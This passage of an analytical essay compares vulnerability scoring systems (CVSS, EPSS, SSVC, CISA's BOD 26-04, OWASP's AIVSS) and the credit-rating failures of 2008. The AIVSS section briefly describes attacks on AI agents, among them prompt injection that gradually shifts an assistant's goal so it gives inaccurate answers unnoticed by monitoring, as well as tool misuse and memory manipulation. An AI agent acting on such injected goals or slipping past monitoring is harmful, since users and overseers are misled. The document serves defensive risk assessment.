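In an earlier experiment, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), people with different backgrounds scored thirty vulnerabilities drawn at random from the hundred that the maintainers of CVSS used to define the standard. Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, in their critique *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), interpret the results to mean that more than half of the participants were not consistently accurate to within four points, a range wider than any of the severity bands.

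Spring and colleagues also object to the formula in CVSS version 3, the current version when they wrote. It gave each answer a weight and multiplied the weights together. An attack over the network counted 0.85, for example, and one that required physical contact counted 0.20. But the answers are ordered categories, and the standard gave no evidence that a network attack was 4.25 times as severe as a physical one. Spring and colleagues argue that people want to know how much risk a flaw poses or how quickly to respond, and that an unjustified severity formula gives them neither.

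One reply is that the formula only has to reproduce what experts would say. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2022) compared version 3 scores with the opinions of the standard's maintainers and found a difference of 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. This close match doesn't answer the objection about risk, because the experts were judging severity. Version 4.0 dropped the multiplication and ranks sets of vectors directly, which seems to make it clearer where the numbers come from.

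Comparisons between versions need care too. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) examined 113 vulnerabilities scored under both version 2 and version 3, and found that their exploitability scores, one component of the total, differed by an average of 5.37 points. Most of that difference comes from the scales, since the component goes up to 10 in version 2 and only to 3.9 in version 3. The version 2 average was 8.26, so the averages would differ by more than four points even if every vulnerability got the maximum under version 3. Because both numbers carry the same label, a reader who didn't know the ranges would mistake the difference for severe disagreement between the versions.

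### EPSS: estimating the chance of attack

The base score leaves out likelihood, but the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also publishes, estimates it separately. EPSS gives the probability that somebody will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. A machine-learning model trained on records of past attacks recalculates this probability daily from information such as the affected product, the type of flaw and whether attack code is public.

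A probability can go into a calculation in a way that a severity score can't. Take two hypothetical flaws in a company's systems:

| | Flaw 1 | Flaw 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | 9.3 (Critical) | 6.9 (Medium) |
| EPSS probability | 0.2% | 30% |
| Loss if attacked | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss over 30 days | $2,000 | $30,000 |

The Medium flaw has 15 times the expected loss. This calculation uses the EPSS figure as the chance of an attack on this company, which is too high because EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will use the flaw against anyone. The company also had to supply its own estimate of the loss. Multiplying EPSS by the CVSS score instead would avoid that work, but it would treat a severity ranking as an amount of harm.

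Small probabilities also add up across many flaws, as they do across repeated attacks on one agent. If 200 flaws each have an independent 0.5% chance of exploitation within 30 days, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 63%, even though someone who looked at the flaws one by one would probably have dismissed them all.

The evidence on how well EPSS works is mixed. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared four systems on 600 vulnerabilities from four months of Microsoft's security updates. The systems often ranked the same vulnerabilities very differently. EPSS gave low probabilities to most of the 13 vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited. Microsoft's Exploitability Index should by definition have given all 13 its top rating, but it didn't.

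The same study looked at CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), a public list of flaws that attackers have used. Of the listed flaws, 275 (22.4%) had no EPSS score before their exploitation was known. The study takes this as a sign that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor. The missing scores show that a company can't rely on EPSS alone, but they are weaker evidence about the quality of the predictions, because EPSS only scores published flaws and attackers sometimes use a flaw before it is published. A fair test of the predictions would check whether about 10% of all the flaws given a 10% probability were later exploited, which requires data on flaws that weren't exploited as well as those that were.

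### SSVC: ending in an action

Much of the Carnegie Mellon group behind the critique later designed an alternative that has no score. In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an analyst works through a decision tree of a few questions, and the last answer leads to an action. CISA's adaptation for government and critical infrastructure has four questions.

Suppose a hospital finds a flaw in the server that runs its patient records. The first question is about exploitation, and the answer is "active" (rather than "none" or "public proof of concept") because attackers are using the flaw elsewhere. The second is whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and the answer is "yes". The third is about technical impact, which is "total" because the attacker gains full control of the server. The last is how much the system matters to the organisation's mission and to people's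 well-being, which for patient records is "high". These answers lead to Act, the most urgent of four outcomes, which means that the hospital should involve its leadership and fix the flaw as soon as possible. The less urgent outcomes are Attend, Track* and Track, the last of which leaves the flaw to the normal update schedule.

An executive who disagrees with the outcome can see which answer led to it and argue, for example, that the server matters less than the analyst thought. By contrast, there is no obvious way to settle whether a flaw deserves 8.7 or 9.1. The tree also includes the organisation's own judgement about the system, which the base score leaves out.

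The tree's drawback is that it puts many different flaws in the same category. Its 36 possible paths lead to only four outcomes, and *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* found that SSVC distinguished between the vulnerabilities in its sample much less than the numerical systems did. A hospital with 300 flaws marked Act still has to decide where to start. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* found that the answer about mission and well-being heavily influenced how SSVC ranked exploited flaws, more than their exploitation did. An organisation that calls all its systems essential would gain little from the tree.

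### Federal rules after June 2026

The US government has moved its own patching rules from CVSS scores to something close to a decision tree. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on June 10, replaces the 2019 order. Agencies must check whether the vulnerable machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. CISA publishes the last three answers for every catalogued vulnerability, so agencies mainly need to know which of their machines are exposed.

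A flaw that gives an attacker total control could score above 9 on CVSS in each of the following cases, but the deadline for fixing it varies. An agency has three days if the machine is exposed, the flaw is in the catalogue and the attack can be automated. It must also check for intruders who have already got in, since a patch doesn't remove them. *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (Netzer, 2026) lists a deadline of 60 days for a flaw with the same technical properties if the machine isn't exposed and the flaw isn't in the catalogue. If the attack can't be automated either, the fix can wait for the next system upgrade.

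Agencies must follow these deadlines from December 7, 2026, and no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, is applying matching rules to its providers from the same date. FedRAMP requires providers to assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't. CVSS 4.0 handles missing threat information in much the same way. This is cautious, but if nobody fills in the missing information, most flaws will look urgent again.

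Critics mostly accept the aim but doubt that agencies can carry it out. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also notes that the answers may be incomplete or hard to verify, and that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers are using but CISA hasn't yet listed. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, cites a Verizon report in which organisations had fully fixed only 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs, who agrees that CVSS alone was never a reliable guide but asks who will make sure that agencies don't treat the risk assessment as a formality.

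The supply of severity scores is also changing. In 2024, NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), fell far behind in analysing new entries. In August 2026 it asked the public how to modernise the database for an era of AI-powered vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). The following month, CISA ended its weekly bulletin, which had grouped new vulnerabilities by severity. Kovacs (2026), in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*, connects this to the June directive.

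### What CVSS is good for

CVSS is still useful, mainly because of the vector. Before 2005, vendors rated flaws on their own scales, and customers had no good way to compare one company's "important" with another's "severe". CVSS introduced a free, common vocabulary with public definitions. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish its vector too, so readers can check the calculation and see which answers they would change.

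This also makes disagreement easier to study. Because each answer is recorded, Wunder and colleagues could identify which metrics confuse people, and FIRST can rewrite their definitions. If analysts had picked a single number from 0 to 10, researchers would have known only that the numbers differed.

The systems that have replaced the base score use some of the same information. BOD 26-04's question about partial or total control overlaps heavily with the CVSS impact metrics, and the payment-card council relies on the vector for its exception. A company could likewise use the vector instead of the score to pick out every flaw that can be exploited over the network without an account or a user's help, and then check which of its exposed machines have one.

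CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon team that maintains SSVC, treats the six groups of CVSS 4.0 as a decision table in its software. The table takes the level of each group and returns a band such as High or Critical. The team deliberately left out the numerical score.

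## AIVSS and the scoring of agent vulnerabilities

CVSS was designed for ordinary software, which can't plan or act on its own. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, describes a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 that lets an attacker query a database. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but it could be catastrophic in an agent that can read the results and email them to a competitor without asking anyone.

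The foundation's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) therefore starts from the CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 19. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, co-published it. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) gave 2026 as the expected year for version 1.0, but version 0.8 still appears to be the latest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also borrowed from CVSS in proposing a similar scale for jailbreaks, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

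### The ten factors and the formulas

An assessor first gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 base score, then rates the agent on ten factors. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0.5 means that the agent has the characteristic in a limited form:

| Factor | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful, such as cloud administration |
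| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain-language prompts directly drive actions |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its environment drive decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same action | Highly variable, with weak safeguards |
| Opacity | Fully traceable decisions | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on other roles or permissions |
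| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | Static | Changes its tools or control flow, or writes and runs code |

The sum of the factors determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the agent's capabilities fill. This increase is called the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

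The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The result is rounded to one decimal place and gets the same label as an equal CVSS score.

The difference between 1.00 and 0.97 can change a score by at most 0.3 points. OWASP argues that attacks on agents are often plain sentences, and that AI can quickly turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. That is plausible, but with such a small difference the score barely reflects whether attackers are using a flaw, one of the main factors in CISA's new patching deadlines.

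### From 2.1 to 7.1

In one of the document's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift an online assistant's goal. The assistant starts giving inaccurate answers, and the monitoring doesn't detect this. The attack is difficult and the direct damage is small, so the CVSS score is only 2.1 (Low).

The assistant gets 1 for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 for autonomy, and 0 for the other three factors. The sum is 6.5. With a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation, the calculation is

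AARS = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08

This rounds to 7.1 (High). OWASP takes such a large increase as a sign that the risk comes mainly from how the company has deployed the agent. It advises reducing the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, or adding human oversight, because patching the flaw alone won't lower the score much.

Under the formula, AIVSS would still be 6.3 if a patch reduced the CVSS score to 0. If engineers instead removed the assistant's long-term memory, made its decisions fully traceable and stopped it from changing its own goals, the factor sum would fall to 3.5 and the AIVSS score to 4.8.

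The advice seems sensible for prompt injection, which nobody knows how to patch completely, but the arithmetic isn't evidence for it. A flaw with a CVSS score of 0 does no harm, so it shouldn't score 6.3 in any agent. It does because the formula adds the agent's share of the gap regardless of what the flaw does. In seven of the document's ten examples, the factor sum is 7.5 or more, which would give a score of at least 7.3 (High) even with a CVSS score of 0.

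The 7.1 also depends on giving the example assistant 1 for self-modification, which is debatable. The scoring rules give 1 to an agent that can alter its tools or control flow, or generate and run code, and 0.5 to one that can update only its own prompts or settings. The assistant changes only its goals, so 0.5 seems closer. That would lower its score to 6.7, which is Medium.

### Ten examples, seven of them Critical

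OWASP scored all ten examples on the assumption that the agent had no effective defences. The last two columns show what the scores would be with the other two mitigation factors:

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS | With partial mitigation | With strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration of several agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
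| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Access control | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 4.7 |

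CVSS rates three of the flaws Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. The range of scores shrinks from 7.3 points to 2.9. The formula causes this narrowing because the lower a flaw's CVSS score is, the more points the agent's capabilities can add. With a factor sum of 6.5, two flaws that are one point apart on CVSS are 0.37 points apart on AIVSS.

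According to OWASP, the increase can "significantly reshuffle the rank order" of flaws, so companies should set priorities by the AIVSS ranking. In OWASP's ten examples, the only change in order is that cascading failures move ahead of identity impersonation, which scored 0.3 points higher before the increase. Companies are also supposed to treat scores with the same label as equal. A team that did so would learn less from AIVSS than from CVSS about which of these flaws to fix first.

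High scores may be right for these examples, since they involve serious attacks on capable agents. A company with simpler agents would see more varied scores. But a company probably needs the most help setting priorities for its most capable agents, and those are the agents whose scores bunch together.

Some of the increase may come from double counting. Assessors are told to include in the CVSS score any harm to other systems the agent can reach. In the tool-misuse example, the agent's access to internal development tools therefore raises the CVSS score and is counted again in the agent's score of 1 for tools.

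### What counts as strong mitigation

A strong mitigation must be effective, validated and consistently enforceable in real use. If the assessor decides that a company's defences meet this standard, even a score of 10.0 drops to 6.7, which is rated Medium. All ten examples would then be rated Medium, including the one in which false data leads an agent to shut down a city's water supply.

A vulnerability with partial mitigation can't be rated Critical under AIVSS, because its score can't exceed 8.3. Yet defences can count as partial mitigation even if they are incomplete, can't be reliably enforced or haven't been tested against realistic attacks.

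The judgement about mitigation can therefore outweigh all ten factors. In the tool-misuse example, moving every factor from 0 to 1 would raise the score by only about 0.6 points, while moving from weak to strong mitigation lowers it by 3.3. OWASP sensibly tells assessors to assume weak mitigation unless they can demonstrate something better. But an assessor who works for the company that wants to release the agent may be under pressure to rate its mitigation as strong.

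Honest assessors can disagree too. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. They disagreed mostly where documents described a control but contained no separate proof of it, such as evidence that a security scan actually blocked unsafe code. An AIVSS assessor has to make a similar judgment when deciding whether mitigation is partial or strong.

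A one-level disagreement about mitigation usually changes the label on the AIVSS scale. Moving from weak to partial mitigation changes it in nine of the ten examples, and moving from partial to strong changes it in eight.

The lowest factor, 0.67, reflects a judgement that no defence can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. OWASP calls it a "provisional anchor" that the framework's designers chose by consensus, and plans to adjust it when companies report how well their defences work. For now, the one-third reduction it makes in the score doesn't correspond to any measured reduction in risk.

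### Does adding the factors make sense?

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. It tells companies never to average them across flaws, and to set priorities by the severity label rather than the decimals. A 9.4 and a 9.7 are both Critical, so they deserve the same priority.

This is good advice, but it makes the boundaries between labels very important. A 6.8 and a 7.2 count as meaningfully different because one is Medium and the other High. Those boundaries come from CVSS, although the document says that AIVSS scores aren't directly comparable with CVSS base scores. Nobody seems to have checked that the boundaries mark real differences in risk between agents.

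The warnings cover arithmetic that people do with finished scores, but the AIVSS formula does similar arithmetic to produce a score. It turns ordered categories into numbers, adds them, and multiplies the sum by the difference between 10 and a CVSS score, which is itself close to a ranking. Spring and colleagues objected to this kind of arithmetic in CVSS version 3.

Suppose two agents have the same flaw, with a CVSS score of 5.0. Agent C has all ten characteristics in limited form, while Agent D has five of them fully and the other five not at all. AIVSS counts a limited characteristic as 0.5 and a full one as 1, so both agents have a factor sum of 5.0 and an AIVSS score of 7.4. But 0.5 is only a label for something between none and full. C would score 6.5 if the value were 0.3 and 8.4 if it were 0.7, while D would stay at 7.4. Without evidence for 0.5, the formula can't show which agent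 is riskier, so the objection still applies to AIVSS.

The equal weights are also hard to justify. A separate table lists the most important factors for each type of risk (for tool misuse, for example, autonomy, tools and language), but the formula doesn't use it. An agent whose decisions are hard to trace gets as many points for that as another gets for broad control of a company's cloud systems.

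The formula is simple enough for anyone to check, and its ten factors make a useful list of things to restrict. But readers need the individual ratings to use the list that way. OWASP's standard file format requires these ratings, yet OWASP elsewhere describes them as optional supporting evidence for the single score. FIRST, by contrast, requires the vector with every published CVSS score.

### Tests of AIVSS

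The best evidence on whether assessors agree comes from an earlier version of AIVSS, 0.5. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) used it to score 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments for users. One person assigned the original scores. Eight others, from universities and industry, then each rated 15 threats from a sample of 25, without calculating the scores themselves. Their ratings produced the original label in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%).

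This is encouraging, especially given how often people change their minds about CVSS ratings. But the study fixed the mitigation factor at 1.0 and the threat multiplier at 0.97, so it didn't test the judgement that can change a score most. Only eight of the 48 threats reached High, and labels match more easily when most threats belong in the same band. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.98).

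The formula has also changed since then. Version 0.5 took the average of the CVSS score and the factor sum, before applying the multipliers. Here are two of the threats that Aviv and colleagues scored, with the results that version 0.8 would give for the same inputs:

| Threat | CVSS | Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading content that the agent reads before a payment is authorised | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 (High) | 9.4 (Critical) |
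| Reuse of an old payment authorisation by a single agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 (Medium) | 9.3 (Critical) |

One of the ten factors differs between the versions, so a new assessment might change the sums slightly. A company that switched versions could see a threat go from Medium to Critical even though its agent had not changed. Assessors might agree on labels even more often under version 0.8, simply because more flaws would be rated Critical.

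There appears to be no published test of whether AIVSS scores predict which flaws attackers will exploit or which will cause the most harm. OWASP describes a December 2025 survey ranking the ten types of risk as "an external validation signal", but the respondents were contributors to the project. They ranked goal manipulation among the top three risks and cascading failures near the bottom, whereas the worked example for goal manipulation scores 7.1 and the one for cascading failures scores 9.4. Each example covers only one scenario, so the two rankings don't have to match, but the survey does little to validate the scores.

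### Release gates and the governance board

OWASP wants companies to use the scores when deciding which agents to release, and proposes two main bodies for this. The first is an AI governance board of senior people from security, law, risk and privacy, a business leader, and someone who can assess the wider effects on people and the organisation. The board decides which kinds of agents the company allows, where they may run and what minimum safeguards they need.

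The second is a risk classification committee of specialists. It uses AIVSS scores and its own judgement to rate each agent High, Moderate or Low before deployment and again during major changes. The rating determines how much review the agent needs before release, whether it needs more red teaming, and whether the board or a small release committee has to approve it.

The proposal doesn't specify how to combine the scores of individual flaws into a rating for the whole agent. Averaging is unsuitable, and using the worst flaw's score would probably rate most capable agents High. Leaving the decision to the committee is reasonable, provided it records its reasons. Otherwise, a director who hears that an agent is "Moderate" can't tell whether it has few dangerous capabilities or an assessor accepted its defences as strong.

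The project is also drafting decision trees for agents based on SSVC, the method that ends in an action instead of a score. It plans to use the trees alongside AIVSS to turn severity labels into decisions that fit each company's circumstances. Companies will need to know which to follow when the two conflict. For ordinary software, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* found almost no agreement beyond chance between SSVC and the numerical systems it examined. Making the AIVSS label one of the questions in the tree would avoid a direct conflict, but if most flaws are Critical, decisions will depend mostly on the other questions.

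## Credit ratings and the 2008 crisis

Credit rating agencies have graded bonds for more than a century, so unlike the makers of AIVSS, they can check their grades against how many borrowers later failed to pay. A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and its rating is an opinion about how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, the three largest agencies, have a fairly good record of grading ordinary companies, but their grades for mortgage securities failed badly in 2007 and 2008.

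### What the letters mean and who pays for them

S&P and Fitch grade bonds from AAA down to D, which means the bond is already in default. Moody's uses an equivalent scale with slightly different letters. Bonds graded BBB− or higher are "investment grade", and the rest are "speculative grade", or junk.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) explains that some ratings reflect the probability of default and others the expected loss, which also depends on how much investors lose in a default. S&P and Fitch use the first method and Moody's uses the second. Suppose two bonds each have a 2% chance of default, but investors would lose 20% of their money if one defaulted and 80% if the other did. The first method gives both bonds the same grade, but their expected losses are 0.4% and 1.6%, so the second method should give them different grades.

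The agencies stress that their grades only rank bonds. But to grade complicated securities, they have to assign a default rate to each letter, and investors naturally read the letters as default rates too.

Investors originally paid for ratings. The agencies began charging borrowers instead in the early 1970s, about when cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share reports (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed for most bonds, which is at most $212,500 on a $500 million bond. If a better grade lowers the interest rate on that bond by 0.1 percentage points, the company saves $500,000 a year. The company paying for the rating therefore wants a high grade, even though investors want an accurate one.

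Financial rules make a high grade even more valuable. Some pension funds and money market funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds. Banks and insurers must keep capital, their own money that can absorb losses, in amounts that depend on the ratings of their assets. Suppose a rule requires 2% capital for a bond graded A and 8% for one graded BB. An insurer holding $100 million of bonds would need $2 million in capital if they were graded A and $8 million if they were graded BB.

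Private contracts and bond indexes work similarly. Before July 2005, an influential index run by the bank Lehman Brothers classified each bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings, so a bond with one BBB− and one BB+ counted as junk. The index then switched to the middle of three ratings, including Fitch's. After that, a Fitch rating could raise a bond with that split to investment grade but couldn't lower its classification. But Becker and Milbourn cite a study of 2002–2008 data that found no sign of companies shopping for ratings in this way.

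Credit ratings estimate whether a borrower will pay, but regulators also relied on them for things the agencies hadn't assessed. Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs* reports that Mary Schapiro, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the official inquiry into the crisis that many regulators had wrongly assumed AAA securities would stay liquid, or easy to sell.

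### The record on corporate bonds

The best argument for ratings is that companies with lower grades do default more often. Coval, Jurek and Stafford list the ten-year default rates that Fitch derived from past defaults and used in its own models. Here are some of them:

| Grade at issue | Default within ten years |
|---|---|
| AAA | 0.19% |
| AA | 0.89% |
| A | 1.85% |
| BBB | 3.74% |
| BBB− | 7.26% |
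| BB+ | 10.18% |
| BB | 13.53% |
| B | 27.67% |
| CCC | 48.52% |

The rate rises at every step across all 20 grades. Fitch may have smoothed the figures, since the rates for the lowest two grades are exactly 77% and 95%, but the difference between 0.19% and 48.52% is far too large to come from smoothing. No score for AI agents is supported by comparable evidence.

Default rates rise very unevenly from one rating to the next. The rate nearly doubles from BBB to BBB− but rises by about 40% from BBB− to BB+. That smaller increase is at the line between investment grade and junk, which has the largest consequences for many buyers.

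Ratings were useful even before any rule required them. John Moody published the first ones in 1909, for American railroad bonds, and based them mostly on public information. *The Value of Ratings* finds that when his grade was lower than the market price implied, investors began to demand a higher return. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed substantially for the bonds he rated. This gap tends to be wide when traders fear the other side knows more than they do, so a simple public grade seems to have reduced that fear.

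### What investors learned from finer grades

For its first 73 years, Moody's used letter grades without numbers. Liu, Seyyed and Smith (1999), in *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes*, date the first refinement to April 26, 1982, when Moody's split most of its grades into three. A bond previously rated A was then rated A1, A2 or A3.

This was close to a natural experiment. Moody's regraded all the bonds at once, without announcing the refinement in advance, and companies' finances hadn't changed. Any change in bond prices was therefore probably due to the extra detail in the grades.

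Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, found that when a company's finer grade was better than investors had expected, its debt gained value and its shares lost value. The reverse happened when the grade was worse. The value of the whole company didn't change. This makes sense if investors were learning how risky the company was, because lenders prefer a steady borrower, while shareholders keep the gains from a risky bet and can leave lenders with part of the losses. Liu and colleagues also found a significant change in the yields of bonds that the refinement moved down.

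The whole-letter ratings had therefore left out information that investors wanted. Fitch's default rates are 3.13% for BBB+, 3.74% for BBB and 7.26% for BBB−, so a reader who sees only the whole-letter rating, without a plus or minus, can't tell whether the risk is about 3% or more than twice that. The price movements show that investors believed the finer grades, though they don't prove that the grades were right.

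Finer grades also require the agency to estimate default risk more precisely. Fitch's ten investment grades cover annual default rates from only 0.02% to 0.75%. An agency with decades of default data on thousands of companies may be able to tell such small rates apart, but it probably can't do so for a new kind of security with little history.

### How two junk bonds become one safe one

In the years before the crisis, most of the rating agencies' growth came from structured finance. In these deals, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool, called tranches, which are ranked by priority. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the junior one is exhausted. Such a security is often called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO).

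Coval and colleagues explain the idea with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default and otherwise pay $1. A bank issues two $1 claims against them. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the chance that both happen is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the bonds always default together, the chance is 10%, and the senior claim is no safer than either bond.

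Between those extremes, let p be each bond's chance of default and ρ the correlation between the defaults, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always coincide. Then

P(both default) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

The next table assumes that the 10% covers ten years, and gives the senior claim the best grade whose default rate in Fitch's list is no lower than the claim's own:

| Correlation | Senior claim fails | Grade | Junior claim fails |
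|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | AA− | 19.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | A− | 18.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | BBB+ | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | BBB− | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | BB+ | 10.0% |

The same senior claim on the same two bonds can be graded anywhere from AA− to junk, depending on how correlated the bonds' defaults are, which the grade doesn't show. Data on each bond's own default rate wouldn't help distinguish these cases, because that rate is 10% in every row. The junior and senior claims' failure rates add up to 20% in each row, so a higher correlation moves some of the pool's expected loss from the junior claim to the senior one without changing the total.

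With three independent bonds and three claims, the most senior claim fails 0.1% of the time, which would earn AAA. A bank can also repeat the process using the claims themselves, creating a product called a CDO-squared. The junior claim on a pool of two bonds fails 19% of the time. If the bank combines two of these junior claims from separate pools, a senior claim on both fails only 3.6% of the time (0.19 × 0.19). That would earn a BBB, although it consists entirely of the riskiest parts of other securities.

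This structure magnifies mistakes in estimating default risk. If each bond's true chance of default is 20%, then even with no correlation between defaults, the junior claims fail 36% of the time and the new senior claim fails 13% of the time, which would give it a BB rating.

Coval and colleagues simulated a more realistic case, with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, and defaults within a pool had a correlation of 0.2. The senior tranche, which covered 88% of each pool's value, earned a AAA rating. The middle tranche earned only BBB−. But when the researchers pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided them into new tranches, both the middle and the senior new tranches earned AAA.

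Raising the bonds' assumed chance of default from 5% to 7.5% left the original senior tranches at AAA but cut the middle tranche of the CDO-squared from AAA to BBB−. At 10%, that middle tranche lost half its expected value and its rating fell below the lowest grade on the scale. The original senior tranches fell to the A range at 10% but lost only 0.01% of their expected value. Two AAA securities could therefore differ enormously in how much value they would lose from a modest error in the estimated default risk, and a buyer who saw only the ratings could not tell them apart.

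A grade also doesn't show when a security is likely to fail. A catastrophe bond, which stops paying after a hurricane or earthquake, is about as likely to fail in good economic times as in bad ones. A senior mortgage tranche fails mainly when many homeowners default at once, which is also when the investor's other assets are losing value. The two could have the same grade, but the tranche should be worth less to most investors.

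### AAA mortgage securities after 2006

The assumptions about mortgages were wrong in several ways. Many of the mortgages in a pool came from the same regions and years, so a fall in house prices hurt them together. Borrowers' finances had also been getting weaker. Subprime loans, for people with poor credit, had grown from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so there was little history for estimating defaults. By 2006, more than half of CDOs, by value, were backed by other structured securities, up from 2.6% in 1998.

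About 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. According to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, Phil Angelides, chairman of the official US inquiry, said Moody's gave its top grade to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, more than 30 every working day. Only four American companies had that grade at the time of the hearing. The 2006 securities were worth $869 billion, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of them.

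According to *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009), Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of all kinds in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them from AAA. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the rating agencies' failures were "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", because banks could not have sold the mortgage securities without the agencies' approval.

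The mass downgrades also helped set off the collapse, according to a Senate report covered in HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*. Rating thresholds probably contributed, because when a security falls below the required grade, every fund with the same rule has to stop buying it on the same day, and some may have to sell.

However, a downgrade isn't the same as a loss, and someone who knew only the 83% would probably have guessed that losses were far larger than they were. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* reports that Ospina and Uhlig studied mortgage securities issued without government backing and found total losses through 2013 of less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of the securities' value before the crisis. Subprime securities rated AAA did well compared with the rest of that market.

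This evidence makes the agencies' ratings of ordinary mortgage securities look better, but it does less to defend their ratings of CDOs built from the riskier tranches. Of the 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs that Merrill Lynch sold in 2007, 27 ended up as junk. And investors who had to sell in 2008 got the market price, which could be much lower than what the security eventually paid.

### Ratings shopping and generous adjustments

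The agencies argued that they had made an honest mistake that nearly everyone else made too. The investor Warren Buffett, whose company was the largest shareholder in Moody's, told the inquiry that the whole American public had believed house prices couldn't fall dramatically. This defence is partly true, but several pieces of evidence suggest that money also affected the grades.

Banks could shop around for ratings. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's unit that rated subprime CDOs, testified that he managed to refuse only one questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Another former Moody's manager, Mark Froeba, testified that banks could keep analysts they disliked off their deals.

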